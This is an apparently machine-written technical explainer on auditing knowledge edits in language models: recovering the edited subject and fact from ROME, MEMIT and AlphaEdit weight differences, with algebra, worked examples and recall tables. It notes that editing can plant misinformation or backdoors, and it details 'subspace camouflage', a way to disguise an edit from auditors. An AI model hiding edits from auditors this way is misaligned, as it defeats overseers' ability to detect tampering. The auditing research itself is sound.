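# Recovering the edited subject and new fact from a rank-one weight difference

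## How a rank-one edit changes a model, and what an auditor compares

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model outputs about one fact, without retraining the model. A language model consists of matrices of numbers, called weights, which together turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, alters one of those matrices so that prompts about one subject get a new answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, chiefly to test where a model stores its facts. Researchers still use it. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements in two older open models, GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7b.

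The base checkpoint holds the model's weights from before the edit, and the edited checkpoint holds the weights from after it. Someone who has both can subtract one from the other. Because ROME changes a single matrix, the result is zero everywhere else. The nonzero part is the weight difference, ΔW. It contains millions of numbers, and it is an open question how much of the edited fact an outsider can recover from them.

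In the standard example, from the method's project page, Meng and colleagues made a small change to a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The edited model treated the tower as a landmark in Rome even when prompted about travelling there from Berlin, and it suggested places in Rome when asked what else was nearby.

### Where the edit goes

In this literature, a fact has three parts: a subject (Eiffel Tower), a relation (is located in) and an object (Paris). The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in" contains the subject and relation, and the model completes it with the object. If an edit changes the completion from Paris to Rome, Paris is the original object and Rome is the new object.

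GPT-type models process a prompt from left to right through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each token has a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that every layer adds to twice. First, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens. Then a two-stage network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds an output computed from that token's hidden state alone. The MLP's first matrix expands the hidden state into a longer vector, a nonlinear function suppresses most of the negative entries, and a second matrix, W, returns the result to the original width. In GPT-2 XL, the vector goes from 1,600 numbers to 6,400 and back. A fourfold expansion is typical, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

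Geva and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that the MLP works much like a lookup table. The long vector in the middle acts as a key, which reflects patterns in the text so far, and the second matrix returns a value for it. They treated each position of the long vector as a separate memory. Meng and colleagues instead treat W as one linear memory, in which any direction in the 6,400-dimensional space can serve as a key. A ROME edit therefore changes entries throughout the matrix, so an auditor won't find it by looking for a handful of altered neurons.

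To learn where the lookup happens, Meng and colleagues took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and added random noise to the subject's tokens. This lowered the probability of the right object by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then copied single hidden states from the original run into the noisy one. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last subject token recovered 8.7 points on average. Most of this seems to come from the MLPs. Restoring their outputs at that token over several neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. There are exceptions, such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where the decisive token was "Mitsubishi".

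ROME makes its edit there, changing the matrix W of one middle layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL) using a key computed at the subject's last token. Words before the subject can affect this key, but words after it cannot, because the model has not yet reached "is located in" when it processes "Tower".

A rank-one edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reversed sentence, so changing both takes two edits. The edited subject also doesn't have to be a name. *CounterMoral* took its key from the last token of a phrase describing an action, and an auditor who checked only a list of people and places would miss an edit like that.

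### How ROME computes the update

ROME first computes the key vector, k*. It runs the base model on several texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" but begin with different random words, records the vector that enters W at the last token of each, and averages these vectors because the same name produces slightly different keys in different contexts. Meng and colleagues mention 50 random openings in the body of the paper but 20 in the implementation details, ten with five tokens each and ten with ten tokens each. The openings help modestly, raising the overall editing score on GPT-2 XL from 86.1 to 89.2.

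The next step is to find the value vector, v*, which is the output that W should give for this key. No formula gives v*, so ROME searches for it by gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. ROME replaces the MLP's output at "Tower" with a trial vector, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts the vector until "Rome" becomes a very likely completion of "The Eiffel Tower is located in". A second term in the objective penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The search stops after at most 20 steps, and no weights change while it runs. Subtracting the base matrix's output for the key from v* leaves the residual vector, `r* = v* − Wk*`, which the edit has to add to that output.

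The last step is to write the pair into W. Many matrices would return v* for k*, and ROME picks the one that least changes W's outputs on ordinary text. To do this, it summarises ordinary keys with the covariance matrix C, the average of kkᵀ over many keys k. C is 6,400 by 6,400 and records how each pair of positions in a key tends to vary together. It is called "uncentred" because the mean is not subtracted first. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys, sampled from Wikipedia articles at every kind of token, not just names.

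The derivation is short. The edit requires `ΔW k* = r*`. Its average squared effect on ordinary keys is `E‖ΔW k‖²`, which equals the trace of `ΔW C ΔWᵀ`. Minimising this under the requirement, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives `ΔW C = Λk*ᵀ`, and so `ΔW = Λk*ᵀC⁻¹`. Multiplying both sides by k* fixes Λ, and the result is

`ΔW = r* k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)`

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the denominator is a single number that sets the scale. Meng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that W is already the best least-squares fit to the facts stored in it. *CoRect* (2026) restates the derivation but minimises the disturbance directly and does not need that assumption.

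The formula also shows what the edit does to everything else. For some other key k, the output of W changes by

`ΔW k = r* (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)`

So the edit moves every output along the line of r*, and only the amount varies. The fraction is 1 for the Eiffel Tower's key. If it were 0.1 for the Louvre's key, the Louvre's output would move by a tenth of r*.

### Rank one, in small numbers

Multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers gives a matrix called their outer product. Each entry is one number from the column times one from the row. A matrix built this way has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of one row and all its columns are multiples of one column.

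Suppose keys and outputs had only two entries each. Let k* = (2, 1) and r* = (3, −1), and let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then `C⁻¹k*` is (0.5, 1), the denominator is 2, and ΔW is the column (3, −1) times the row (0.25, 0.5):

| | first key entry | second key entry |
|---|---|---|
| first output | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| second output | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Multiplying this matrix by k* gives (3, −1), as it should. The column factor is r*. The row factor points along (1, 2) instead of the key's direction, (2, 1), because C⁻¹ tilts the key away from the direction in which ordinary keys are large. To recover the key, an auditor has to reverse the tilt, which requires C or a decent estimate of it.

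The real matrix in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, a little over ten million entries. A rank-one change to it is fully specified by one column and one row, 8,000 numbers in all.

Singular value decomposition is the usual tool for separating the two factors. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, `σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …`, in which every u and v has length one and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. For an exact ROME edit, only σ₁ is nonzero. In the small example, σ₁ is about 1.77, with u₁ along (3, −1) and v₁ along (1, 2). The factors' individual lengths and shared sign are lost, because doubling one factor and halving the other, or flipping the sign of both, leaves their product unchanged. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, later editors in the same family, write many facts at once, so their differences have a higher rank.

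Edits made with the code that Meng and colleagues released do not quite follow the published formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the problem to a mix of two keys. The code uses the averaged key k* in the row factor but in two other places uses the key from the plain prompt without random openings, here k°:

`ΔW = (v* − Wk°) k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k°)`

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same thing and measured the damage. In ordinary edits of GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60. In a set of edits that badly damaged the model, it averaged 0.04, which made the update very large. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 69 to more than 26,000 in the worst case. In nearly all of the damaging edits, the subject was a single token at the start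 of the prompt, where keys are unlike those at any other position. Using one kind of key throughout fixes the problem, and Gupta and colleagues call their corrected version r-ROME.

The bug changes the column factor and the overall scale, but the row factor still follows the averaged key. The part of the difference that depends on the subject therefore keeps its direction, so the bug is less of a problem for an auditor than it may seem.

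### What the auditor has, and what the auditor wants

The auditor has both checkpoints and a guess at the editing method, but does not know which fact changed. This is realistic when the base model is public and somebody else has released a modified copy. The auditor can start from the weight difference when guessing the method, since a rank-one change to one MLP matrix in a middle layer looks a lot like ROME. This is not proof, because Knowledge Editor, an older method that Meng and colleagues compared with ROME, also makes rank-one changes, which it predicts with a separately trained network.

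*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the auditor more information. In the main setting of its method, KSTER, the auditor knows the editing algorithm and its settings, and has the covariance matrix and lists of candidate subjects and prompts that include the correct ones. The method depends heavily on the last assumption, because ranking candidates cannot return a name that is missing from the list. By contrast, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the auditor doesn't have the base weights and so can't subtract them from the edited weights.

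Youssef and colleagues worry about people who use editing to plant misinformation, bias or backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) in a model that others then download. Recovering the edit would expose the falsehood. Sun and colleagues start from edits with a good purpose, such as making a model stop giving out someone's phone number. The number is still somewhere among the base checkpoint's billions of weights, and the weight difference shows where to look, so the edit can single out the person it was meant to protect. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the technique can help auditors as well as people seeking private information, and they recommend it for auditing.

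"Recovering the edit" can mean four different things, and success at one of them does not imply success at the others:

- **Which subject?** The Eiffel Tower enters the difference through k*, and so through the row factor. The auditor can compute keys for any list of names with the base model and compare.
- **Which relation?** Location has no factor of its own. It affects the difference mainly through v*, because the search for v* used a prompt about location. An auditor who has found the Eiffel Tower may still not know whether the edit concerned its city, its height or its architect.
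- **Which new object?** Rome also enters through v*, and so through the column factor, mixed with whatever else the gradient search put there.
- **Which original object?** Nobody has to tell ROME about Paris. In the official code, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, an edit request consists of a prompt template, a subject and a new target (in the sample request, "{} plays the sport of", LeBron James and football). The old answer leaves a trace only through Wk*, the base output that the residual subtracts. The more promising route is to work out the subject and relation first and then put the question to the base model.

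Most experiments on these questions use edits from two datasets. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test whether an editing method can install false statements to which the model assigns low probability. It has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects and 749 objects. Each record names the subject, the relation, the true object and a false replacement, so a researcher can score an attempt to recover any of the four. It also contains reworded prompts and prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the true object.

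On 7,500 of these records, ROME made the new object more probable than the original in almost every case on GPT-2 XL, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For the neighbours, the true object was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. The dataset's make-up also affects how to interpret recovery results. A blind guess at the subject has about one chance in 20,000 of being right, but a relation has only about 60 objects on average, so an auditor who knows the relation has far fewer candidates for the new object.

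The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions and answers. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records from it, each with a fact, a rewording and an unrelated fact. ROME installed the target answer 99.8% of the time, but unedited GPT-2 XL already gave it in 22.2% of cases, so in many zsRE edits the original object and the new object are the same.

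## Algebra: what the weight difference determines

The auditor starts with ΔW and wants the key vector and the residual vector back. Most of the work is a single multiplication. ROME's derivation passes through the line `ΔW C = Λk*ᵀ`, and the editor then multiplies both sides by C⁻¹ to get the update. Multiplying ΔW by C goes back a step:

`ΔW C = r* k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)`

Every row of this product is a multiple of the key vector k*. Its columns, like those of ΔW, are multiples of the residual vector r*.

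Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived the rule before ROME, in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. They used it to change what image generators draw, for example so that trees grow out of church towers. They noted that the direction of the rows depends only on the key and on C, not on the stored value. In their networks further nonlinear steps follow the matrix, so they had to find the column factor by optimisation, but they held the row direction fixed. An auditor looking for the subject therefore doesn't need to know how the editor chose the new output. An edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin would have rows in the same direction as one that moved it to Rome.

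The editor has to invert C, but the auditor only multiplies by it. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) explain in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* when C is invertible. C is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each sampled key, so in GPT-2 XL it has an inverse if at least 6,400 of the keys are linearly independent. Editors sample far more keys than that, so the condition holds in practice. Meng and colleagues define C only up to a constant factor, which is enough for the auditor because doubling C doubles the length of each row of `ΔW C` but doesn't change its direction.

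### One missing number

Like any rank-one matrix, the weight difference does not determine the lengths of its factors or their shared sign. In a ROME edit, sending k* to r* is therefore equivalent to sending 2k* to 2r*, or −k* to −r*, so the difference determines the pair only up to a shared scale factor, which may be negative.

A matched subject supplies that number. The auditor runs the base model on the name, records the key, and multiplies:

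`ΔW k* = r*`

This gives r* with the right length and sign. Multiplying the edited matrix by the same key gives v*, because ROME's edit is computed to satisfy that equation.

The auditor can read r*, up to sign and scale, from the columns of the weight difference before identifying any subject. The value vector, `Wk* + r*`, is harder to recover because its first term depends on the subject. If the auditor tries the wrong name, the edited matrix returns that name's base output plus some multiple of r*.

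### A worked example

Take the small example again, with a third key entry added. C has 4, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, k* = (2, 1, 0) and r* = (3, −1). The update only gains a column of zeros:

`ΔW = [[0.75, 1.5, 0], [−0.25, −0.5, 0]]`

Suppose the auditor has two candidate subjects: A, which was edited and has the key (2, 1, 0), and B, which has the key (1, 2, 0). Whether two vectors point the same way is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones.

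The rows of ΔW point along (1, 2, 0), which is B's key, so an auditor who compared the raw rows with the candidates would wrongly pick B. Multiplying by C scales the first column by 4 and gives [[3, 1.5, 0], [−1, −0.5, 0]]. These rows point along (2, 1, 0), so A is the best match.

| Candidate | Cosine with rows of ΔW | Cosine with rows of ΔW·C | ΔW times the candidate's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, key (2, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 1.0 | (3, −1) |
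| B, key (1, 2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.8 | (3.75, −1.25) |

The last column shows that the edit moves B's output by 1.25 times r*, further than A's, although the two keys have the same length and B was not the intended subject. Because of C⁻¹, the update acts most strongly in directions that ordinary keys rarely take, and B's key points further in such a direction than A's. So the name whose output changes most inside the edited layer is not necessarily the edited name. Both changes lie along (3, −1), so someone who guesses the wrong name still recovers the direction of r*.

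### Two keys in the released code

The released code's mix of the averaged key k* and the plain-prompt key k° changes the last step of the recovery. With the code's formula,

`ΔW k° = v* − Wk°`

exactly, and the edited matrix returns v* for k° instead of k*. Multiplying ΔW by the averaged key gives the same direction with a different length, off by the factor `(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k°)`. The factor is close to 1 when the two keys are similar. In the edits that wreck the model its denominator is close to zero, and the recovered vector comes out much too long.

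In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues tested r-ROME and a second repair, p-ROME, which uses the plain key everywhere. Across 5,000 separate edits of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the overall editing score was 89.3 for the original code, 92.2 for r-ROME and 91.4 for p-ROME. All three versions work well on single edits, so an auditor may encounter edits made with any of them.

| Version | Rows of ΔW·C lie along | Key that returns the residual exactly |
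|---|---|---|
| Published formula, r-ROME | averaged key k* | averaged key k* |
| Released code | averaged key k* | plain key k° |
| p-ROME | plain key k° | plain key k° |

For most names, it probably matters little whether the key is computed with text in front of the name. The exceptions are the single-token subjects at the start of a prompt that cause the collapses. Yang and colleagues edited these cases with the averaged key throughout. The models did not collapse, but they mostly failed to give the new answer when the prompt began with the bare name, because the bare name's key was too far from the key used in the edit. When the researchers put one of the random openings in front of the test prompt, the edit worked in every collapse case on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. An auditor should therefore compute candidate keys with some text in front of the name.

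### Many edits at once

For a batch edit with MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), let K be the matrix whose columns are the keys of the N edited facts, and R the matrix of their residuals. MEMIT doesn't insist that every key return exactly its new value, since thousands of strict demands could conflict. It minimises a sum of squared errors instead, and the solution is

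`ΔW = R Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹`

Here C includes a weight that sets how strongly the method protects ordinary outputs, 15,000 in the case of GPT-J.

The edited keys now appear inside the inverse, so it is less obvious that multiplying by C will help. Sun and colleagues use the Woodbury identity, a standard formula for the inverse of a matrix plus a low-rank correction, to rewrite the update:

`ΔW = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹`

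I is the identity matrix. To check the result, multiply both versions on the right by `C + KKᵀ`; each gives RKᵀ. The C⁻¹ now stands at the end, where multiplying by C removes it:

`ΔW C = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ Kᵀ`

Each row of this product is a weighted sum of the edited keys. The span of the rows, called the row space, equals the span of the edited keys if neither K nor R has redundant columns.

The individual keys are harder to see than in the single-edit case. Two edits produce a plane, and nothing in the plane marks which two directions belong to subjects. Sun and colleagues therefore test whether each candidate lies in the space. They take the singular value decomposition of `ΔW C`, keep its N leading right-hand vectors as the columns of a matrix V, and score a candidate with key k by

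`ρ = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖`

This is the fraction of the key's length that lies inside the space. It is 1 for a key in the space and 0 for one perpendicular to it. With a single edit, it reduces to the absolute value of the cosine, so the unknown sign doesn't affect it.

The test separates edited names from unedited ones less clearly as the batch grows. A random direction in 6,400 dimensions would score about √(100/6,400) = 0.125 against a space spanned by 100 keys. Real keys tend to share some directions, so unedited names probably score higher than that.

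The rank of ΔW gives the number of edits, again provided that no column of K or R is redundant. Sun and colleagues argue that redundancy is very unlikely in so many dimensions unless two edits have both the same subject and the same prompt. But in models that process text from left to right, two edits with the same subject can be redundant even if their prompts differ. "LeBron James plays the sport of" and "LeBron James was born in" both begin with the name, and later words can't affect its key. If the editor puts the same random openings in front of both prompts, the two edits have identical keys, their residuals add up, and together they contribute only one to the rank.

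The rank also cannot exceed the width of the hidden state. The MEMIT paper reports a run of 10,000 edits on GPT-J, whose hidden state has 4,096 entries. In that run, the rank no longer equals the number of edits, and the row space is too small to contain all their keys.

Because MEMIT only approximates its targets, ΔW·K is not exactly R. For one edit, ΔW·k* equals r* multiplied by s/(1 + s), where `s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*`. In the worked example s is 2, so the auditor would get (2, −0.67) instead of (3, −1). For a batch, once the auditor has identified all the subjects, they can recover R exactly using `R = ΔW K (I + G⁻¹)`, where G is `KᵀC⁻¹K`. Unlike the subject search, this correction requires the weight that MEMIT gave to C.

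A single MEMIT edit confined to one layer is therefore a scaled-down copy of the ROME edit, so an auditor cannot tell the two methods apart by the direction of the weight difference. They also perform almost identically. In single-layer edits of GPT-2 XL on 1,000 CounterFact records, *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* reports overall scores of 89.57 for ROME and 89.51 for MEMIT. The same paper introduces EMMET, a batch editor that keeps ROME's equality constraint. In exact arithmetic its ΔW·K equals R, but for numerical stability the implementation adds a small constant to the matrix it inverts, which makes the match approximate.

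In practice an auditor can usually recognise MEMIT because it changes several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), MEMIT computes the target at the last of these layers and divides the shortfall by the number of layers still to edit, so layer 3 receives a sixth of it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds that the method recomputes the keys and the remaining shortfall after changing each layer. Therefore only the keys at the shallowest edited layer, the one Sun and colleagues analyse, come from an unedited model. For a deeper layer, the auditor should compute the keys with the edited checkpoint, because its lower layers are the same as those the editor used to compute that layer's keys.

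A series of ROME edits to one matrix is simpler. The keys at that layer depend only on what comes before the matrix, so earlier edits don't change them. The rows of the accumulated `ΔW C` therefore still lie in the span of the edited keys. However, multiplying the total difference by one subject's key gives the combined effect of all the edits on that subject, not just the effect of its own edit.

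AlphaEdit loses part of the key for good. It replaces C⁻¹ with a projection matrix P, which deletes the directions that the preserved keys occupy:

`ΔW = R (I + KᵀPK)⁻¹ KᵀP`

The rows are already sums of projected keys, so the auditor skips the multiplication by C and projects the candidates with P as well. Sun and colleagues prove that the deleted part of a key cannot be recovered from the difference, even by somebody who knows R. If P deleted the first entry in the worked example, A's key would become (0, 1, 0) and B's (0, 2, 0), and no calculation on ΔW could distinguish them. In a real model, recovery depends on whether names still differ enough in the directions that P keeps.

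### When recovery is guaranteed

Sun and colleagues prove that their ranking returns exactly the edited subjects of a MEMIT batch under four assumptions:

- The list of candidates contains every edited subject.
- K and R both have full column rank, which means that no edited key or residual is a weighted sum of the others.
- Every unedited candidate's key makes a larger angle with the space of edited keys than any edited subject's key does, by at least some fixed amount δ.
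- C is positive definite, and so has an inverse.

The angle is the arccosine of ρ. Under these assumptions, the N edited subjects have the N highest scores, and an angle of at least δ separates the lowest-scoring edited subject from the highest-scoring unedited candidate.

The first part of the proof uses only linear algebra to show that the row space of `ΔW C` is the space of edited keys, given full rank and an invertible C. The second part, which identifies the edited subjects from that space, is much weaker because it relies almost entirely on the assumption that their keys make the smallest angles with the space. If the auditor's keys were identical to the editor's, the edited subjects would have an angle of zero, and the assumption would only exclude other names that happened to lie close to the space. But the auditor doesn't know the original prompt, so Sun and colleagues compute every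 candidate's key from one generic template, "The mother tongue of {} is {}". The theorem therefore holds only if a key depends much more on the name than on the words before it.

Sun and colleagues tested ten famous names, including Albert Einstein and Marie Curie, in ten templates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At the shallowest layer that MEMIT edits, the keys for a given name were highly similar across templates, and more than half of the model's attention went to the subject's tokens. This supports the assumption that the key identifies the subject, but ten well-known people are an easy test. A father and son with nearly the same name would be a harder test, particularly because the key comes from the subject's last token.

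An auditor can check some of the other assumptions more easily than others. Anyone who has computed C can test whether it has an inverse. The argument for full rank, which concerns high-dimensional vectors, is plausible but has the exceptions described above. The auditor cannot confirm from ΔW that the candidate list is complete, but if no candidate scores well, the list may be incomplete. Experiments are needed to determine how often the ranking succeeds on real edits.

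A second theorem covers an auditor who has only an estimate C′ of the covariance matrix. The recovered rows then span the space of `C′C⁻¹K`, which is tilted away from the true one. Recovery is still exact if

`‖C′ − C‖ < sin(δ/2) / ‖C⁻¹V‖`

where the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector of length one, and the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the space of edited keys. The guaranteed gap between edited and unedited candidates shrinks from δ to `δ − 2 arcsin(‖C′ − C‖ ‖C⁻¹V‖)`.

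In the worked example, the angle between A and B is 36.9 degrees, so sin(δ/2) is 0.316. Since `‖C⁻¹V‖` is 0.5, the theorem allows an error of up to 0.63. If the auditor gets only the first diagonal entry of C wrong, and its true value is 4, the theorem guarantees the right answer for any estimate between about 3.4 and 4.6. The auditor actually picks A correctly for every estimate above 2. Comparing the raw rows amounts to an estimate of 1, so it fails.

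The bound is therefore cautious, at least in this example. It also depends on the scale of C′, which does not affect the ranking. Doubling C would make the bound fail here without changing any score, so the auditor should match the scales before applying it. Sun and colleagues add that the error typically falls with the square root of the number of sampled keys, so halving it takes about four times as much text. Their measurements suggest that the method needs far less data than one might expect.

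### What the algebra leaves open

The relation has no factor of its own, and multiplying by C does not produce one. If one editor changes the Eiffel Tower's city and another changes its architect, using prompts that both begin with the name, the two weight differences have the same row factor and differ only in r*. That vector can't be split algebraically into a part for the relation and a part for the object. Turning it into words is a task for interpretability methods.

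The subject search works because words before the subject, such as "The architect of" in "The architect of the Eiffel Tower is", hardly change the key. Those words could in principle leave a trace of the relation in the key, but the better the search works, the less the row factor can reveal about the relation.

**The editing formula.** Multiplying by C is the right step only if the editor used C⁻¹. The demand that the edit change the output for k* by r* doesn't settle this, because for any vector a that is not perpendicular to k*, the update

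`ΔW = r* aᵀ / (aᵀk*)`

satisfies it. ROME's requirement of least disturbance to ordinary text selects `a = C⁻¹k*`, and other procedures select something else. One step of ordinary gradient descent on a single token, for instance, gives rows along the key itself, and multiplying by C then tilts a direction that needed no correction. In the worked example this would be harmless, as A would still beat B by 0.94 to 0.55, but nothing guarantees that in general.

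The weight difference alone cannot reveal a wrong assumption, because any rank-one matrix, written as a column u times a row aᵀ, is a valid ROME edit with key Ca and residual `(aᵀCa)u`. The only check is whether Ca resembles the key of an actual name. If a candidate from a long list scores near 1, that is good evidence for both the subject and the formula, since a match that close is unlikely to be an accident.

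It is weaker evidence against somebody who wants to mislead the auditor. Sun and colleagues propose a defence, subspace camouflage, that exploits the freedom to choose a. It mixes the keys of unrelated, real subjects into the true key and uses the mixture k̃ in the row factor, while keeping the output for the true key unchanged:

`ΔW = r* k̃ᵀC⁻¹ / (k̃ᵀC⁻¹k*)`

As an extreme case, let k̃ in the worked example be B's key. The update becomes [[0.3, 2.4, 0], [−0.1, −0.8, 0]]. Multiplying it by A's key still gives (3, −1), so A receives exactly the intended edit. But multiplying it by C gives rows that point along (1, 2, 0), the direction of B's key, so B gets a perfect score.

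Sun and colleagues prove that the disguised update is identical to a genuine ROME edit with key k̃ and a rescaled residual, here (5.1, −1.7). The auditor therefore cannot detect the disguise from the weight difference without independent knowledge of r*. The disguise does disturb ordinary outputs more. In this example, the trace of `ΔW C ΔWᵀ`, the measure of disturbance that ROME minimises, rises from 5 to 6.8.

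## Experiments that match the difference against candidate subjects

Multiplying a ROME weight difference by C gives the direction of the edited subject's key. The auditor can match that direction to a name only if each name's key stays much the same across sentences and different names have different keys. These conditions have to be tested on real models because they don't follow from the algebra. Sun and colleagues tested them in the first stage of KSTER, using three models with six to eight billion parameters.

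### From a direction to a name

For a ROME edit, the search has three steps:

1. Multiply ΔW by C and take the leading right-hand singular vector of the product. This is the recovered direction.
2. Put each candidate subject into one fixed sentence, "The mother tongue of {} is", and run the base model on it. Record the vector that enters the edited matrix at the last token of the name.
3. Compute the cosine between that vector and the recovered direction, ignore its sign, and rank the candidates by it.

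The auditor returns the top-ranked name as its answer. For a batch edit, it scores names by ρ instead of the cosine and returns as many names as the rank of ΔW.

The search involves no training. Each candidate needs one forward pass, which can stop at the edited layer because later layers don't affect the key.

The fixed sentence often makes no sense for the subject. CounterFact includes Windows 8.1, for example, which has no mother tongue. But only the words "The mother tongue of" come before the name, so the search works as long as they have little effect on the key.

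### Why one sentence is enough

In the test of ten famous names on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each name's key stayed much the same across ten templates. The templates were fairly varied, with one beginning "Considering their family background and early upbringing" and others introducing the person's religion, employer or place of death, but all of them concerned people's lives. Comparing a name with itself also can't show whether two different names have different keys.

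A failure of batch editing also suggests that the key depends mostly on the subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) reports that MEMIT works less well when several edits in a batch share a subject. MEMIT takes the key from the subject, so these edits require the matrix to return different values for the same key. This would be much less of a problem if the rest of the prompt had a large effect on the key.

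A long passage before the subject changes the key. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before CounterFact subjects in Llama-2. The share of an edit that would still reach the new key k, measured by the ratio `(kᵀC⁻¹k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)` from ROME's formula, fell from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9. Even so, ROME edits worked in about 90% of cases. An auditor has no reason to use such a long passage, and ROME's own random openings are only five or ten tokens long, so a short sentence is closer to what the editor used.

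In the most convincing test, Sun and colleagues repeated the search itself on batches of 100 edits with four other sentences, which they say they did not cherry-pick. One was about the subject's yearly income in dollars and another about the subject's address. The other two gave almost no context, and one of these began with the subject's name. Changing the sentence never moved recall by more than three percentage points for a given model, dataset and editor, and the lowest recall was 0.93. Recall was still between 0.94 and 0.99 when the name came first, probably because few of the subjects were single tokens, which have unusual keys in that position.

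### How often the search finds the subject

In each run, Sun and colleagues sampled facts from the first 2,000 records of CounterFact or zsRE, edited them, and then ranked the subjects of the same 2,000 records. They did five runs for each combination of editor, batch size, dataset and model, using GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The auditor returned as many names as there were edits, and recall was the share of edited subjects that appeared among those names. Random guessing would give a recall of about 0.05 with 100 edits and 0.0005 with one.

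On ROME edits, recall was 1.00 for all three models and both datasets. Each run contains only one ROME edit, so each of the six settings was tested on only five edits. This is weak evidence for any one setting, since a method that succeeded 60% of the time would get all five right about 8% of the time. The 30 edits together are stronger evidence, since a method that succeeded 90% of the time would get all 30 right only about 4% of the time. The true success rate on lists like these is therefore probably above 90%, but 30 edits are too few to distinguish 95% from 100%.

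The batch edits provide far more data. Runs of 10, 50 and 100 edits give 800 edits for each combination of editor, model and dataset, or 9,600 in total, although the samples overlap.

| Model | Edits | CounterFact, MEMIT | CounterFact, AlphaEdit | zsRE, MEMIT | zsRE, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-J | 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
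| Llama-3 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Recall ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 and, on the larger batches, was well above that of a baseline that used only the two models' outputs. AlphaEdit deletes part of every key, but this did not measurably reduce the auditor's recall, evidently because the remaining part is enough to distinguish most names.

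These results are also relevant to ROME, because finding the subject is probably harder after a batch of edits than after one. After a single edit, a wrong name ranks first only if its key is closer to one particular direction than the right name's key is. A wrong name can score high after 100 edits if its key is close to any combination of 100 directions. The comparison isn't exact, since ROME and MEMIT can edit different layers, but it would be surprising if the search did much worse on single edits than on batches.

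The misses also seem to be narrow. Sun and colleagues give the average rank of the edited subjects for Llama-3 and MEMIT, as a control in an experiment on disguised edits. If all 100 edited subjects took the top 100 places, their average rank would be 50.5. The actual average on CounterFact was 50.83, the same as if 99 subjects filled the first 99 places and the last came 133rd out of about 2,000. An auditor who looked a little further down the ranking would therefore find most of the missing names, but would also include more false ones.

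On zsRE the average was 47.42, which is lower than is possible with 100 different subjects. So some edits in those batches must have shared a subject or produced tied scores.

### Longer lists, less data and repeated editing

Two thousand candidates is a short list for an auditor who doesn't know what the edit was about. Sun and colleagues therefore added names from IMDb, a database of people in film and television, and searched again for the subjects of 100 MEMIT edits.

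| Dataset and model | 2,000 names | 100,000 names | 10 million names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
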